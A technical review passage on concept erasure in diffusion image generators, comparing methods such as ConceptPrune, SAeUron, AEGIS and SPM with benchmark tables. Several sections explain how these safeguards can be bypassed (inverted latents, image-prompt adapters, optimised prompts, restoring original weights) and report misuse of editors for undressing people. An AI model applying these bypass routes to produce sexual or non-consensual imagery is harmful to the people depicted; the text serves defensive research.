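The list z has many more entries than x, but TopK keeps only the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active directions. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², plus a small term that keeps features from falling out of use. Training needs no concept labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

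Suppose x = (2.2, 1.7) and b = 0. The encoder gives a "church" feature a strength of 2, a "sky" feature 1 and a "dog" feature 0.1. With K = 2, the dog feature drops out. If the church direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the sky direction is (1, 0), the reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.01. Setting the church feature to zero leaves (1, 0), which contains only sky. Real features rarely separate concepts this cleanly, and the edit doesn't remove any information about churches in the sky feature or the reconstruction error.

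### SAeUron: suppressing features during sampling

*SAeUron* (2025), by Cywiński and Deja, attaches sparse autoencoders to cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser and suppresses chosen features during generation. The method mainly targets styles and objects. Cywiński and Deja report the best results to date on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing both, along with robustness to adversarial attacks. They warn that performance depends heavily on the quality of the autoencoder and that accuracy is lower for concepts absent from its training data.

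They put the added generation time at 10%, but other groups measured far more. *Concept Acupuncturist* reports a 73% increase on SDXL-Turbo. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Huang and colleagues measured 11.6 seconds per image with the defence and 3.1 without it.

### Using an autoencoder to classify prompts

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) places the autoencoder in the text encoder instead of the denoiser. There it processes each word piece's embedding between two of the encoder's layers. To erase "Bill Clinton", the method selects the strongest features of "Bill" and "Clinton" for removal, except any that a list of ordinary concepts also activates. "Nudity" and "person", for example, share features of the human body, and keeping those intact should protect pictures of people. To erase several concepts, the method combines their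 feature lists, without more training.

The autoencoder reconstructs embeddings imperfectly, so passing every prompt through it would slightly damage them all. Tian and colleagues therefore use the reconstruction error to decide whether a prompt contains an erased concept, and leave the embedding unchanged if it doesn't. This classifier is "zero-shot" because it needs no separate training on labelled examples. In their test, the errors for 50 erased celebrities were clearly separate from those for 100 other celebrities, 100 artistic styles and 30,000 everyday captions.

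The published rule flags a prompt when the reconstruction error is below a threshold. This makes sense if the error is measured before the edit and the autoencoder reproduces the erased names unusually well. If the error is measured after the edit, one would expect the rule to flag prompts above the threshold, because removing features increases the error. The main description of the method doesn't make clear which reconstruction the rule uses.

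Tian and colleagues argue that erasing a concept from the text embedding is enough to keep it out of the image, because the embedding largely determines the content. That assumption fails for inverted latents, because the denoiser is unchanged and will complete them as before. An image-prompt adapter also bypasses this defence, because its image features never enter the text encoder.

### Concept Acupuncturist: writing the correction into the weights

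In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues use sparse autoencoders only to prepare training data. Existing public autoencoders cover four blocks of SDXL-Turbo's denoiser. Each one represents the change that its block makes to the image features. Xiahou and colleagues adapt SAeUron's way of scoring features. They run 50 prompts per concept and compute, for each feature f,

score(f) = μ_c(f)/Σμ_c − μ_other(f)/Σμ_other

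where μ_c(f) is the feature's average activation on prompts with the concept, μ_other(f) is its average on other prompts, and each sum runs over all features in the block. If a feature accounts for 30% of the total activation on nudity prompts and 10% on other prompts, it scores 0.2. The method edits the block that contains the highest-scoring feature, and in that block it changes every feature with at least a fifth of the top score.

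It multiplies the top feature by a negative factor, from −5 for parachutes to −9 for churches, and the others by proportionally smaller amounts. This is closer to negative guidance than to deletion. If the church feature from the earlier example were the top one, its strength would go from 2 to −18, and the output would be (−9.8, −14.4) instead of (1, 0).

Finally, the decoder turns the altered features into a corrected output for the block. Fine-tuning trains the block to produce this output from the original input and to leave its output unchanged on prompts without the concept. The finished model runs without the autoencoder.

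Nudity depended mostly on one feature, and suppressing that feature alone removed nudity in the examples. For churches, suppressing any one of the five most active features did not fully remove the building. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier no longer detects the concept when SDXL-Turbo uses four sampling steps. Higher is better.

| Model | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
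|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.6 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| ConceptPrune | 71.2 | 66.1 | 21.6 | 21.2 |
| SAeUron | 24.8 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 97.6 | 62.5 | 70.4 | 46.0 |

The abstract emphasises an average gain of 36 points over the best competing method, measured with a single sampling step. The four-step results, a gain of 24 points, are more informative because the classifier already fails to find Van Gogh's style in 58% of the images the unedited model makes in one step.

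The edit has side effects. On some nudity prompts, the whole person disappears, and one-step Van Gogh erasure can change the main subject. Erasing two concepts from the same block is harder than erasing one. After a second round of training for parachutes, the success rate for churches fell from 80% to 64%.

### How AEGIS steers attention heads

AEGIS, by Huang and colleagues, also looks for internal parts that carry a concept, but it finds them using visual synonyms, such as "spilled dark red paint" for blood.

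An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. In AEGIS, Huang and colleagues compare each head's output on a prompt with its output on a fixed anchor prompt, "A photo of a nude person". They train a logistic regression on these similarities to distinguish 60 visual synonyms for nudity from 60 ordinary prompts. A penalty pushes most of the regression's weights to zero, and AEGIS selects the heads with the largest remaining weights, which is 9% of the heads at its setting for nudity.

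During sampling, AEGIS changes the output v of each selected head:

v_new = v − α ω ‖v‖ â

ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a)/β))

Here a is the head's output on the anchor prompt and â is a scaled to length 1. For nudity, α is 6 and β is 0.01. Suppose v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and â = (1, 0). The cosine is 0.6, far above β, so ω = 1 and the new output is (3 − 6 × 5, 4) = (−27, 4). If the cosine is zero or negative, the output doesn't change. Because β is so small, even a slight similarity produces nearly the full change.

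Steering this strongly works only if the heads are well chosen. Steering randomly chosen heads also removed nearly all nudity, but it ruined the images, with an FID of 260 compared with 69 for the selected heads.

### Why did ConceptPrune do so much better than SAeUron?

Huang and colleagues used a detector to count exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detector can count several parts in one image, and it also counts feet, armpits and bellies.

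| Prompts | Unedited | SAeUron | ConceptPrune | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 313 | 93 | 11 | 5 |
| MMA | 1,876 | 1,524 | 49 | 1 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 348 | 282 | 22 | 11 |
| Visual synonyms | 252 | 201 | 15 | 5 |

SAeUron removed 70% of the detections on I2P prompts but only about 20% on the other three sets. ConceptPrune removed between 94% and 97% on all four, so its protection depended much less on how the prompts were worded. On visual synonyms, ConceptPrune and AEGIS differed only in detections of less sensitive body parts. Each left four exposed female breasts, compared with 87 for SAeUron and 97 for the unedited model.

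Huang and colleagues argue that pruning and autoencoder methods both miss visual synonyms because they locate the concept with explicit prompts. But ConceptPrune and SAeUron both do this, so it can't explain the difference between them. A more likely reason is that SAeUron was used outside its main purpose, which is erasing styles and objects, and it is less accurate on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training. ConceptPrune also changes feed-forward layers throughout the denoiser, which may leave fewer alternative paths. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

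The strength of the edit also matters. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, SAeUron removed nudity from all images on the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its FID of 310 means it also ruined unrelated images. In Huang and colleagues' test, its FID was 80, against 69 for the unedited model, and most visual synonyms still worked. The two tests measured FID against different reference images, but they still appear to have used very different settings of SAeUron, so their results are weak evidence about autoencoders in general.

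AEGIS had an advantage on visual synonyms because Huang and colleagues used prompts of that kind to choose its heads. When they gave the same kind of data to other methods, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 0% for ESD, from 17% to 0% for AdvUnlearn and from 11% to 7% for ConceptPrune, compared with 3% for AEGIS. They say the added data clearly reduced quality, and ConceptPrune's FID did worsen from 72 to 83. But AdvUnlearn's FID and CLIP score for nudity erasure both improved.

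AEGIS is also much weaker on FLUX.1, where it lowered the success rate of visual synonyms from 85% to 40% and that of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 86% to 48%.

### Conflicting results on adversarial prompts

Xiahou and colleagues ran three prompt tests for nudity on SDXL-Turbo. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | I2P | MMA | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.3 | 42.0 | 36.6 |
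| ConceptPrune | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| SAeUron | 4.6 | 11.5 | 18.1 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 3.3 | 16.6 | 6.0 |

UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ConceptPrune 65% of the time in the ConceptPrune paper, but only 1.4% of the time in tests by Xiahou and colleagues. The difference is probably because Chavhan and colleagues optimised prompts against the pruned model for the ConceptPrune paper, while the later tests reused prompts optimised on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Those reused prompts rarely work on the pruned model, but an attacker with the weights can search for new ones.

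The evidence on SAeUron is less consistent. SAeUron cut the success rate of MMA prompts by nearly three quarters here, but only from 73% to 58% in Huang and colleagues' test. For parachutes, the reused UnlearnDiffAtk prompts succeeded more often against SAeUron (34%) than against the unedited model (29%).

Huang and colleagues also optimised prompts to avoid triggering AEGIS, and almost none produced unsafe images. But the attack only reduced the selected heads' similarity to the anchor while keeping the prompt close to the original, with no term that rewarded nudity. If those heads represent nudity, reducing their similarity to the anchor also removes the content the attacker wants. An attack that also rewarded unsafe images would be a harder test.

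### Do these edits work without a prompt?

The robustness tests of ConceptPrune, Concept Acupuncturist and AEGIS use text prompts. None of the three papers reports how often inverted latents or image prompts recover the erased concept, so the claim that deleting neurons or internal features works for any input remains untested for these methods.

ConceptPrune has the strongest argument for resisting image inputs and latents, because its deleted weights are missing from both the conditional and the unconditional prediction, at every step and for every input. If a latent that shows nudity activates the same hidden units as the word "naked", pruning weakens their effect. But the method identifies those units using only the early steps of prompted sampling, so it can miss units that matter in later steps, where image-to-image generation from a lightly noised picture begins.

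An attacker with the weights can also compute the inverted latent on the pruned model. Inversion can succeed even on a randomly initialised network, so removing 0.12% of the weights is unlikely to prevent it. Latents computed on the original model would give a fairer test of whether pruning removed anything the model uses to generate the concept without a prompt. Comparing the pruned model with a copy that has the same number of randomly chosen weights deleted would show how much of any protection depends on which weights are removed.

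Concept Acupuncturist edits a block that processes the image as well as the text, so its correction could apply to latents. However, the block is trained to change its output when the prompt contains the concept and to keep it otherwise. An inverted latent under the empty prompt combines an image of the concept with text that doesn't mention it. The training data has no such case, so the block might leave its output unchanged.

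AEGIS could fail for a different reason. According to its analysis, visual synonyms act mainly through deep cross-attention layers. With an empty prompt, the values in those layers come from an embedding that doesn't contain the concept, so the similarity to the anchor may be too low to trigger the push. The selected heads also don't include an image-prompt adapter's own cross-attention layers.

### Can someone with the weights remove the defence?

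SAeUron, AEGIS and the text-encoder method of Tian and colleagues leave the original weights in place, so, as with IRECE, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the defence. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which trains its autoencoder with supervision, also leaves the base weights unchanged. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which trains features to separate by concept, notes that autoencoder methods in general don't write the forgetting into the model's parameters.

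Huang and colleagues design AEGIS for a hosted service, where the operator controls the code. But they also assume an attacker who may have full access to the model's parameters. Such an attacker could run the model without AEGIS, so the paper's test with optimised prompts is relevant only to attacks on the service.

ConceptPrune and Concept Acupuncturist change the model's weights, and their releases contain no module to detach. An attacker may be able to locate ConceptPrune's edit by looking for zeros, since trained weights are almost never exactly zero, but can't recover the old values from them. Anyone with a copy of the original model can restore those values, or replace Concept Acupuncturist's edited block with the original one. Copies of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo are already public, so these edits offer more protection for a new model whose developers release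 only the erased version.

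## How can erasure cover image-prompt adapters and image-editing models?

An image-prompt adapter adds new layers to a generator, so a concept can return through them even after someone has edited or pruned the original weights. Image-editing models pose a different problem because every request includes a picture. There is much less evidence on erasure for either than for text prompts.

### How an adapter feeds in a picture

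In *IP-Adapter*, a frozen CLIP image encoder turns the picture into a single embedding, and a small trained network converts this into the four vectors that Co-Erasing also uses. Every cross-attention layer gets a second pair of key and value matrices for these vectors, and its output becomes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V + λ softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d) V′

The keys K and values V come from the text, while K′ and V′ come from the picture. Both attention terms use the same queries Q, and λ sets the weight of the picture term. To generate from a picture alone, the adapter's developers leave the text prompt empty and set λ to 1.

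UCE, for example, changes only the matrices that produce K and V. Suppose one channel of a layer outputs 0.8 for "Van Gogh" and 0.2 for the empty prompt, and erasure lowers the output for the name to 0.2. If someone leaves the prompt empty and supplies a Van Gogh painting that contributes 0.6, the output is 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.8, the same as for the name before erasure.

Fine-tuning a whole cross-attention layer also changes the queries, which affects the image term. But the queries only control how much of each image vector a position receives, so the content of those vectors stays the same.

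An existing adapter will probably work on an erased model. IP-Adapter, trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, also worked on version 1.4 and on three community models fine-tuned from version 1.5. An erased model is another fine-tuned copy of the same base. Training a new adapter on the erased model wouldn't necessarily keep the concept out, because an adapter learns to reproduce its training pictures and can relearn the concept if they include it. IP-Adapter's training set contained about 10 million captioned pictures from two open collections.

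A defence can act in the image encoder, in the adapter's own matrices or in the denoiser.

### Safer image encoders

Every image prompt passes through the encoder, so an encoder that doesn't represent a concept should keep it out of the adapter. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP to respond less to unsafe content and uses the resulting text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), a successor, reports that this encoder lowered the average score for unsafe content on I2P prompts from 37.1 to 16.1, while its own text encoder scored 16.0. These tests used text prompts, so they don't show what happens when a user supplies an image.

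The closest evidence on image encoders comes from captioning. The SafeR-CLIP paper reports how LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, captioned real explicit images after its image encoder was replaced. On one set of images, a classifier judged 66.8% of the captions unsafe when the encoder had been fine-tuned only on safe data, compared with 31.5% for Safe-CLIP's encoder. SafeR-CLIP did as well as Safe-CLIP or better. Safety tuning therefore removes much, but not all, of the unsafe information.

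A generator might recover more or less than LLaVA does, because LLaVA uses features from many image patches, while the standard IP-Adapter uses one embedding of the whole image. Using Safe-CLIP with IP-Adapter would also require more training. Safe-CLIP's text encoder replaces the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which comes from a smaller CLIP model than IP-Adapter's image encoder. Developers would have to apply the same safety tuning to the larger encoder or retrain the adapter for the smaller one.

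*Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that FARE, an adversarially trained image encoder, made IP-Adapter more robust to disguised harmful images, though it may handle faces less well because they are rare in its training data. But FARE's training doesn't teach the encoder to hide what a picture shows, so it doesn't protect against openly explicit pictures.

Neither approach protects against image-to-image generation or inverted latents, because those inputs reach the denoiser through Stable Diffusion's image compressor without passing through CLIP. As with AdvUnlearn's text encoder, anyone with the weights can also restore the original encoder.

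### Erasing in the adapter or the denoiser

There seems to be little published work on training erasure into an image-prompt adapter. In principle, developers could adapt UCE's calculation to the image matrices, so that embeddings of concept images produce the same keys and values as embeddings of harmless pictures. This would be harder than editing the response to a name, because "Van Gogh" has one standard embedding, while each of the thousands of paintings by him or in his style has its own. The paintings also contain things like wheat fields and faces, which the adapter should still reproduce.

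A cleaned adapter could protect many models, because it would work on any model fine-tuned from the same base. But it would mainly suit hosted services, where the operator chooses which adapter to run. On an openly released model, users can attach the original public adapter instead.

Changing the denoiser avoids this weakness because every adapter relies on the denoiser. SafeGen edits self-attention layers and ConceptPrune edits feed-forward layers. Both kinds of layer process features from text and pictures, so these edits could weaken a concept from either source. But the published tests of SafeGen, ConceptPrune and Co-Erasing don't use image prompts.

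An erasure that works under the empty prompt may still fail with an adapter. When IP-Adapter runs with empty text, guidance compares a prediction that uses the picture with one that uses neither text nor picture. VisualErase trains the denoiser without an adapter, so it might move only the second prediction away from the concept. Guidance would then push the result back towards the concept, which is also a risk when VisualErase is used for editing. Only a test with the adapter attached could show whether this happens.

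### SPM: an eraser that adjusts to the prompt

Some erasure methods are themselves adapters. They add small modules that remove a concept, whereas IP-Adapter adds modules that bring in a picture. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, introduced SPM, short for "concept-SemiPermeable Membrane". It adds two vectors to a layer with weight matrix W and input x:

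y = Wx + γ (v_regᵀ x) v_sig

v_reg measures how strongly the input matches the concept, and v_sig is the correction. Training uses ESD's negative guidance, but pushes the prediction towards and past a chosen replacement concept instead of the empty prompt. A retention loss keeps predictions for other text embeddings unchanged, and it samples embeddings more often the less they resemble the concept.

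The multiplier γ applies only during generation. It is either the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept's name or the share of the name's word pieces that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a long prompt ending "in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to the name, but γ is 1 because the prompt contains the full name.

This rule can leave the concept largely intact when the prompt is a picture. With empty text, no word pieces match, so γ depends only on the CLIP similarity between the empty prompt and the concept's name, whatever the picture shows. Suppose a layer outputs 0.8 for the concept and the full correction is −0.6. At γ = 1 the result is 0.2, but at γ = 0.1 it is 0.74, almost unchanged.

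An operator could calculate γ from the image prompt instead, since CLIP embeds pictures as well as text. The operator could also fix γ at 1, so that the correction no longer depends on the prompt. Replacing W with W + v_sig v_regᵀ would then merge the correction into the layer permanently, leaving no separate module for a user to detach. However, Lyu and colleagues introduced the variable multiplier to protect other concepts when several erasers run together, so fixing it could increase side effects. Training also uses only text prompts, so v_reg may not detect a concept that comes from a picture.

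### What SPM's transfer tests show

Lyu and colleagues trained erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without retraining, to version 1.5 and three popular community models. In their examples, the erased concepts disappear while other pictures stay similar. Like IP-Adapter, the erasers transfer because all these models have the same architecture and closely related weights. A generator with layers of different sizes would need new eraser vectors.

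Reusing an eraser across models saves time when an operator runs several of them. Training an eraser for one concept takes 1.2 hours on an A100 graphics processor, regardless of how many models use it. Lyu and colleagues estimate that erasing 20 concepts from five models and generating 60 images with each model takes 24.5 hours, compared with 70.25 hours for ESD. But each eraser adds 0.15 seconds per image, so using 20 of them increases generation time from 3 seconds to 6.

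SPM's erasure also changes other concepts fairly little. After Snoopy was erased, pictures of Mickey Mouse had an FID of 28 from the original model's pictures with SPM, compared with 129 with ESD. But CLIP classified only 20% of SPM's pictures from Snoopy prompts as the replacement concept rather than Snoopy, compared with 78% of ESD's. Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient because Snoopy is gone from their example pictures. Because CLIP had only two labels, it may have counted some successful erasures as failures, but the gap between the methods is large. For nudity, SPM reduced detections on the I2P prompts by 85.3%.

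### Receler: an eraser after each cross-attention layer

*Receler* adds a small network after every cross-attention layer. Together these networks have 0.37% as many parameters as the denoiser. Each one produces a correction, which the model adds to the layer's output. Training uses ESD's loss and the adversarial prompts described earlier. Another loss term penalises corrections outside the region that responds to the concept's name, which should protect the rest of the picture.

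The added networks contribute less to Receler's robustness than its training method does. With ESD's loss applied to the whole model, paraphrased prompts produced the erased object in 39.4% of images. Training only the added networks with the same loss lowered this to 34.9%. Adding both the regional penalty and adversarial prompts lowered it to 17.6%, while recognition of other objects rose from 77.4% to 82.1%.

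Receler has no multiplier based on the prompt, so its networks also run when the text is empty. If they come after the point where IP-Adapter adds its image term, their input also contains features from the image prompt. This makes Receler a better candidate than SPM for blocking image prompts. But it was trained only on text, and it failed against M-ErasureBench's inverted latents, so running on every input isn't enough.

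The paper doesn't test whether the networks transfer to other generators. To erase several concepts, the developers average the corrections from separately trained erasers. If only one of two erasers responds to a picture, averaging halves its correction, which could weaken protection as the list of concepts grows. SPM adds its corrections instead. *FlowErase-OPD* trains a single LoRA to imitate several models, each with one concept erased. This method is for Flux models that generate pictures from text.

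### Unlearning in models that complete pictures

A separate line of research concerns models whose main input is an image. *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) covers models that fill in the missing part of a picture. A model counts as having forgotten a picture if it can no longer complete it faithfully. As in other machine unlearning, the target is a forget set of training images, usually chosen for privacy, rather than a concept wherever it appears.

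These models consist of an encoder E, which turns the incomplete picture into a representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into a full picture. Li, Hsu and colleagues train only the encoder, with the loss

L = ‖E_new(T(x_r)) − E_orig(T(x_r))‖ + α ‖E_new(T(x_f)) − E_orig(T(n))‖

T removes part of a picture, x_r is a picture to retain, x_f is one to forget, and n is random noise. The first term keeps the representations of retained pictures the same. The second makes the encoder represent a picture to forget as if it were noise, so the unchanged decoder fills the missing part with something close to noise.

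Li, Hsu and colleagues argue that Gaussian noise is the best target because, among distributions with the same mean and covariance, it has the greatest KL divergence from the pictures to forget. This isn't true as stated. A uniform distribution can have the same mean and variance as a Gaussian, yet the KL divergence from the Gaussian to the uniform distribution is infinite because the uniform distribution never produces the Gaussian's extreme values. Noise can still be a useful target, and the experiments test it directly.

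The experiments used random classes from two large image collections, half to forget and half to retain. The main test removed a square of 128 by 128 pixels from the centre of each picture. The table shows FID against the real pictures before and after unlearning. A higher value is better for the forget set and a lower one for the retain set. VQ-GAN and the masked autoencoder are older generators that don't use diffusion.

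| Model | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 14.6 → 107.9 | 12.2 → 13.4 |
| VQ-GAN | 14.4 → 83.4 | 14.4 → 15.0 |
| Masked autoencoder | 84.1 → 153.0 | 56.7 → 59.9 |

All three models became much worse at completing the pictures they were meant to forget and only slightly worse at completing the others. The method also worked when pictures from unrelated classes replaced the original retain set. In that test, the diffusion model's FID was 75.5 on the forget set and 17.9 on the retain set.

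With a smaller gap of 64 by 64 pixels, the diffusion model's completed pictures from the forget set still had a CLIP similarity of 0.88 to the originals, down from 0.96. Some of that similarity probably comes from the part of the picture outside the gap. An editing model usually receives the whole picture, so a gap-filling test is weak evidence of how it would behave.

### Choosing how much to forget

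The weight α gives little control over the balance between forgetting and retention. In one VQ-GAN test, raising it from 0.05 to 1 increased the forget-set FID only from 169 to 185 and the retain-set FID from 92 to 95. *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum with a limit. Let f₁ be the distance between the model's output on forgotten pictures and its noise target, and f₂ the change in its output on retained pictures. Training minimises f₂ while keeping f₁ ≤ ε, so a smaller ε requires more complete forgetting.

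Each update subtracts a multiple of a direction g from the weights:

g = ∇f₂ + η ∇f₁

η = max(0, (ψ − ∇f₂ · ∇f₁)/‖∇f₁‖²)

ψ sets how quickly f₁ must fall. For example, let ∇f₂ = (1, 0), ∇f₁ = (−0.5, 1) and ψ = 0.75. Following ∇f₂ alone would make f₁ rise, because the dot product of the two gradients is −0.5. The formula gives η = (0.75 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1 and g = (0.5, 1). A small step against this direction lowers f₁ at the required rate of 0.75 and also lowers f₂, at a rate of 0.5.

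Feng and colleagues first find the strictest and most lenient useful values of ε, then train models at values between them. The table shows their results for a diffusion model when half of each picture is missing. Similarity means CLIP similarity to the real pictures.

| Setting | Forget FID | Retain FID | Forget similarity | Retain similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1 | 81.5 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
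| Li, Hsu and colleagues' method | 149.2 | 98.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Strictest ε | 165.1 | 95.4 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Midway | 118.8 | 71.4 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Most lenient ε | 90.0 | 53.0 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The limit controls how much the model forgets, and the strictest setting beats the earlier method on every measure. The effect on retained pictures is less clear because, at the two looser settings, FID on the retain set is better than the original model's but similarity to the real pictures is worse.

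In Feng and colleagues' masked autoencoder, FID on the retained pictures worsened from 14.9 to 68.5 at the strictest setting, which doesn't fit their description of the loss on those pictures as minor or almost nil. They also prove that each solution is Pareto optimal, meaning no other model does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The proof assumes both losses are convex near the solution, which is often false for large neural networks.

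Neither paper tests the removal of a concept such as nudity, and Li, Hsu and colleagues list removing pornographic content among the uses they haven't verified. Their definition of forgetting also fits poorly with one of the main abuses of editing models. When someone asks a model to undress a person, the uploaded photograph usually shows the person clothed, so a forget set of nude pictures wouldn't cover it. Adding clothed people to the forget set would cover it, but would make the model fail on ordinary portraits.

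### Editors that follow written instructions

An instruction-driven editor takes a picture and a request such as "remove the sunglasses". InstructPix2Pix, an early example, was trained on pairs of pictures from before and after an edit. *ACE*, the paper on Attentional Concept Erasure, treats such editing as separate from concept erasure, and much of the erasure literature seems to do the same. Recent work on Flux also concentrates on generation from text. *EraseAnything++* (2026), for example, adapts ESD's loss to Flux and suppresses chosen words in the prompt. The other method called ACE was tested on editing, but with general text-to-image models and an inpainting model.

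There is very little published evidence on erasure inside instruction-driven editors, although people already misuse these models. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, seven of the nine complied with a request for a topless version of a person with the same pose and face. The researchers used the same direct prompt each time and didn't try to get around any safeguards.

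To study demand, AI Forensics also set up editing pages that recorded requests without generating any images. Over seven days, the pages received more than 1,000 prompts and pictures. Of these requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones (about 61% of all requests) were attempts to undress someone. Women were the targets in 95% of the undressing requests, and nearly 7% involved children. People who found these pages may not be typical users of editing models, so the percentages don't show how common such requests are elsewhere.

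Seven of the nine models complied, which shows that popular open editors often lack effective protection against even a plain request. This result doesn't measure how well erasure works, because it is unclear from the account whether any of the nine had undergone it. The account also gives no reason why the other two didn't comply.

AI Forensics recommends that Hugging Face filter prompts and scan finished pictures. Scanning the output works whether the request came through text, an image prompt or a latent. But it covers only pictures generated on the platform, not those that people make with downloaded models.

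Developers could adapt VisualErase's training to build protection into an editor's weights, though this approach is untested. For undressing requests, the uploaded photograph serves as the concept-removed counterpart, so developers could train the editor to return it unchanged. Training would have to cover many wordings of the request as well as empty instructions. It would also need ordinary clothing edits as retention examples, such as replacing a coat with a T-shirt, so that the editor doesn't learn to block every change of clothes.

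## Do low recovery rates show that the concept is gone?

VisualErase has the lowest recovery rates under TINA+ in the comparisons so far, between 0% and 6%. Rates this low may mean the model can no longer produce the concept, but they could also come from a strict judge or from attacks that miss the defence's weak points. High rates are ambiguous too, because a probe that starts from a picture of the concept may simply copy that picture.

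### How the judge changes the nudity results

Xiang and colleagues replaced NudeNet with a stricter rule for judging nudity. An image counts as nude only if female breasts, genitals, an anus or bare buttocks are recognisable. If clothing, a mosaic or strong blur hides them, the erasure counts as successful.

The rule relies mainly on LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks images for unsafe content. One question asks whether such anatomy is visible, and the other whether the picture as a whole is a nude. For each question, the margin m is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". With s as NudeNet's highest confidence for the relevant body parts, an image counts as nudity if

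m_anatomy ≥ 1.0 and m_whole ≥ 1.640625 and (m_anatomy ≥ 2.5 or s ≥ 0.70)

Suppose the margins are 1.8 and 2.0 and NudeNet's confidence is 0.6. LlavaGuard leans towards "Yes" on both questions, but the image doesn't count because it meets neither half of the last condition.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent under the new rule, then under NudeNet alone.

| Model | TINA+ | UnlearnDiffAtk |
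|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 42.4 / 100 | 39.8 / 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 44.9 / 92.4 | 0.7 / 23.2 |
| SalUn | 47.5 / 73.7 | 0 / 13.4 |
| STEREO | 47.5 / 97.5 | 0 / 25.4 |
| VisualErase | 0 / 19.5 | 0 / 30.5 |

By both NudeNet and the new rule, VisualErase resists TINA+ far better than the other defences, but their results differ on whether any nudity remains. For UnlearnDiffAtk's optimised prompts, VisualErase ranks last of the four defences by NudeNet, while all four score at or near zero by the new rule.

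There is good reason to distrust NudeNet here. It flagged 36 of VisualErase's 118 cases under UnlearnDiffAtk, but the eight that Xiang and colleagues show include male torsos, armour and puppets. Because they chose those eight, we can't conclude that the other flagged cases are also harmless.

Xiang and colleagues set the thresholds using 83 labelled images and kept them fixed for every model and attack. On those images, the rule produced no false positives among 64 negatives and found 15 of 19 positives, a recall of 78.9%. They accept missing some nudity because they want every reported success to be real. With so few positives, the true recall could be from about 54% to 94%. The accuracy figures may also be optimistic, because they come from the same images used to set the thresholds, all of which have clear labels.

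Imperfect recall alone is unlikely to explain the zero result. If the rule misses about a fifth of nude images, it would miss three out of three only about 1% of the time. The greater risk is that the rule has lower recall on VisualErase's outputs, some of which contain a censor-like blur. The definition of success favours a model that blurs, so the results could be biased even though the judge isn't told which model made each image.

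The same group, Xiang and colleagues, used NudeNet alone when it presented TINA+ as an attack, and reported an average success rate of 91.7% against eight nudity defences. Under the new rule, the average for the same eight is about 44%, roughly the rate for the unedited model. The group published both sets of figures for VisualErase, so readers can compare them. Having people outside the group grade how recognisable the blurred images are would be more convincing than either measure.

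### When a probe can copy its picture

An inverted latent comes from a picture of the concept, so it may carry the picture's content even if the model has retained nothing about the concept. Suppose an untrained denoiser always predicts zero noise. Inversion then only shrinks the latent. At α = 0.1, a value of 1 becomes 0.1, and sampling scales it back up to 1, which recovers the picture exactly without any information from the denoiser.

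Xiang and colleagues tested for this with a randomly initialised denoiser and 50 pictures per concept. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which a classifier found the concept.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA, starting from a partly noised picture | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

TINA, the group's earlier probe, adjusts each latent until it satisfies the exact sampling formula. Standard inversion only approximates each step, by reusing the noise prediction from the previous latent. TINA's inversion is therefore more accurate, but it also makes copying slightly easier.

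TINA+ adds a check on the latent's length. If z is the clean latent and D is the number of values in it, the expected squared length at timestep t is

α_t² ‖z‖² + σ_t² D

As the noise increases, a latent's squared length should approach D, which is 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the zero-noise example, it shrinks towards zero instead. TINA+ penalises latents whose squared length is more than 10 standard deviations below the expected value. For pure noise, one standard deviation is about 181, so the penalty starts just below 14,600.

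The check, which M-ErasureBench doesn't use, removes the false recoveries from the untrained network. But a latent of normal length could still contain a faint copy of the picture.

An untrained network is also a weak control, because a trained denoiser has learned how edges, skin and faces usually look and might rebuild the face of someone who was not in its training data. As with AVCE's audit, a better control would be a model trained without any pictures of the concept. Pictures of something too recent to be in the training data would also work. The TINA+ paper reports neither control.

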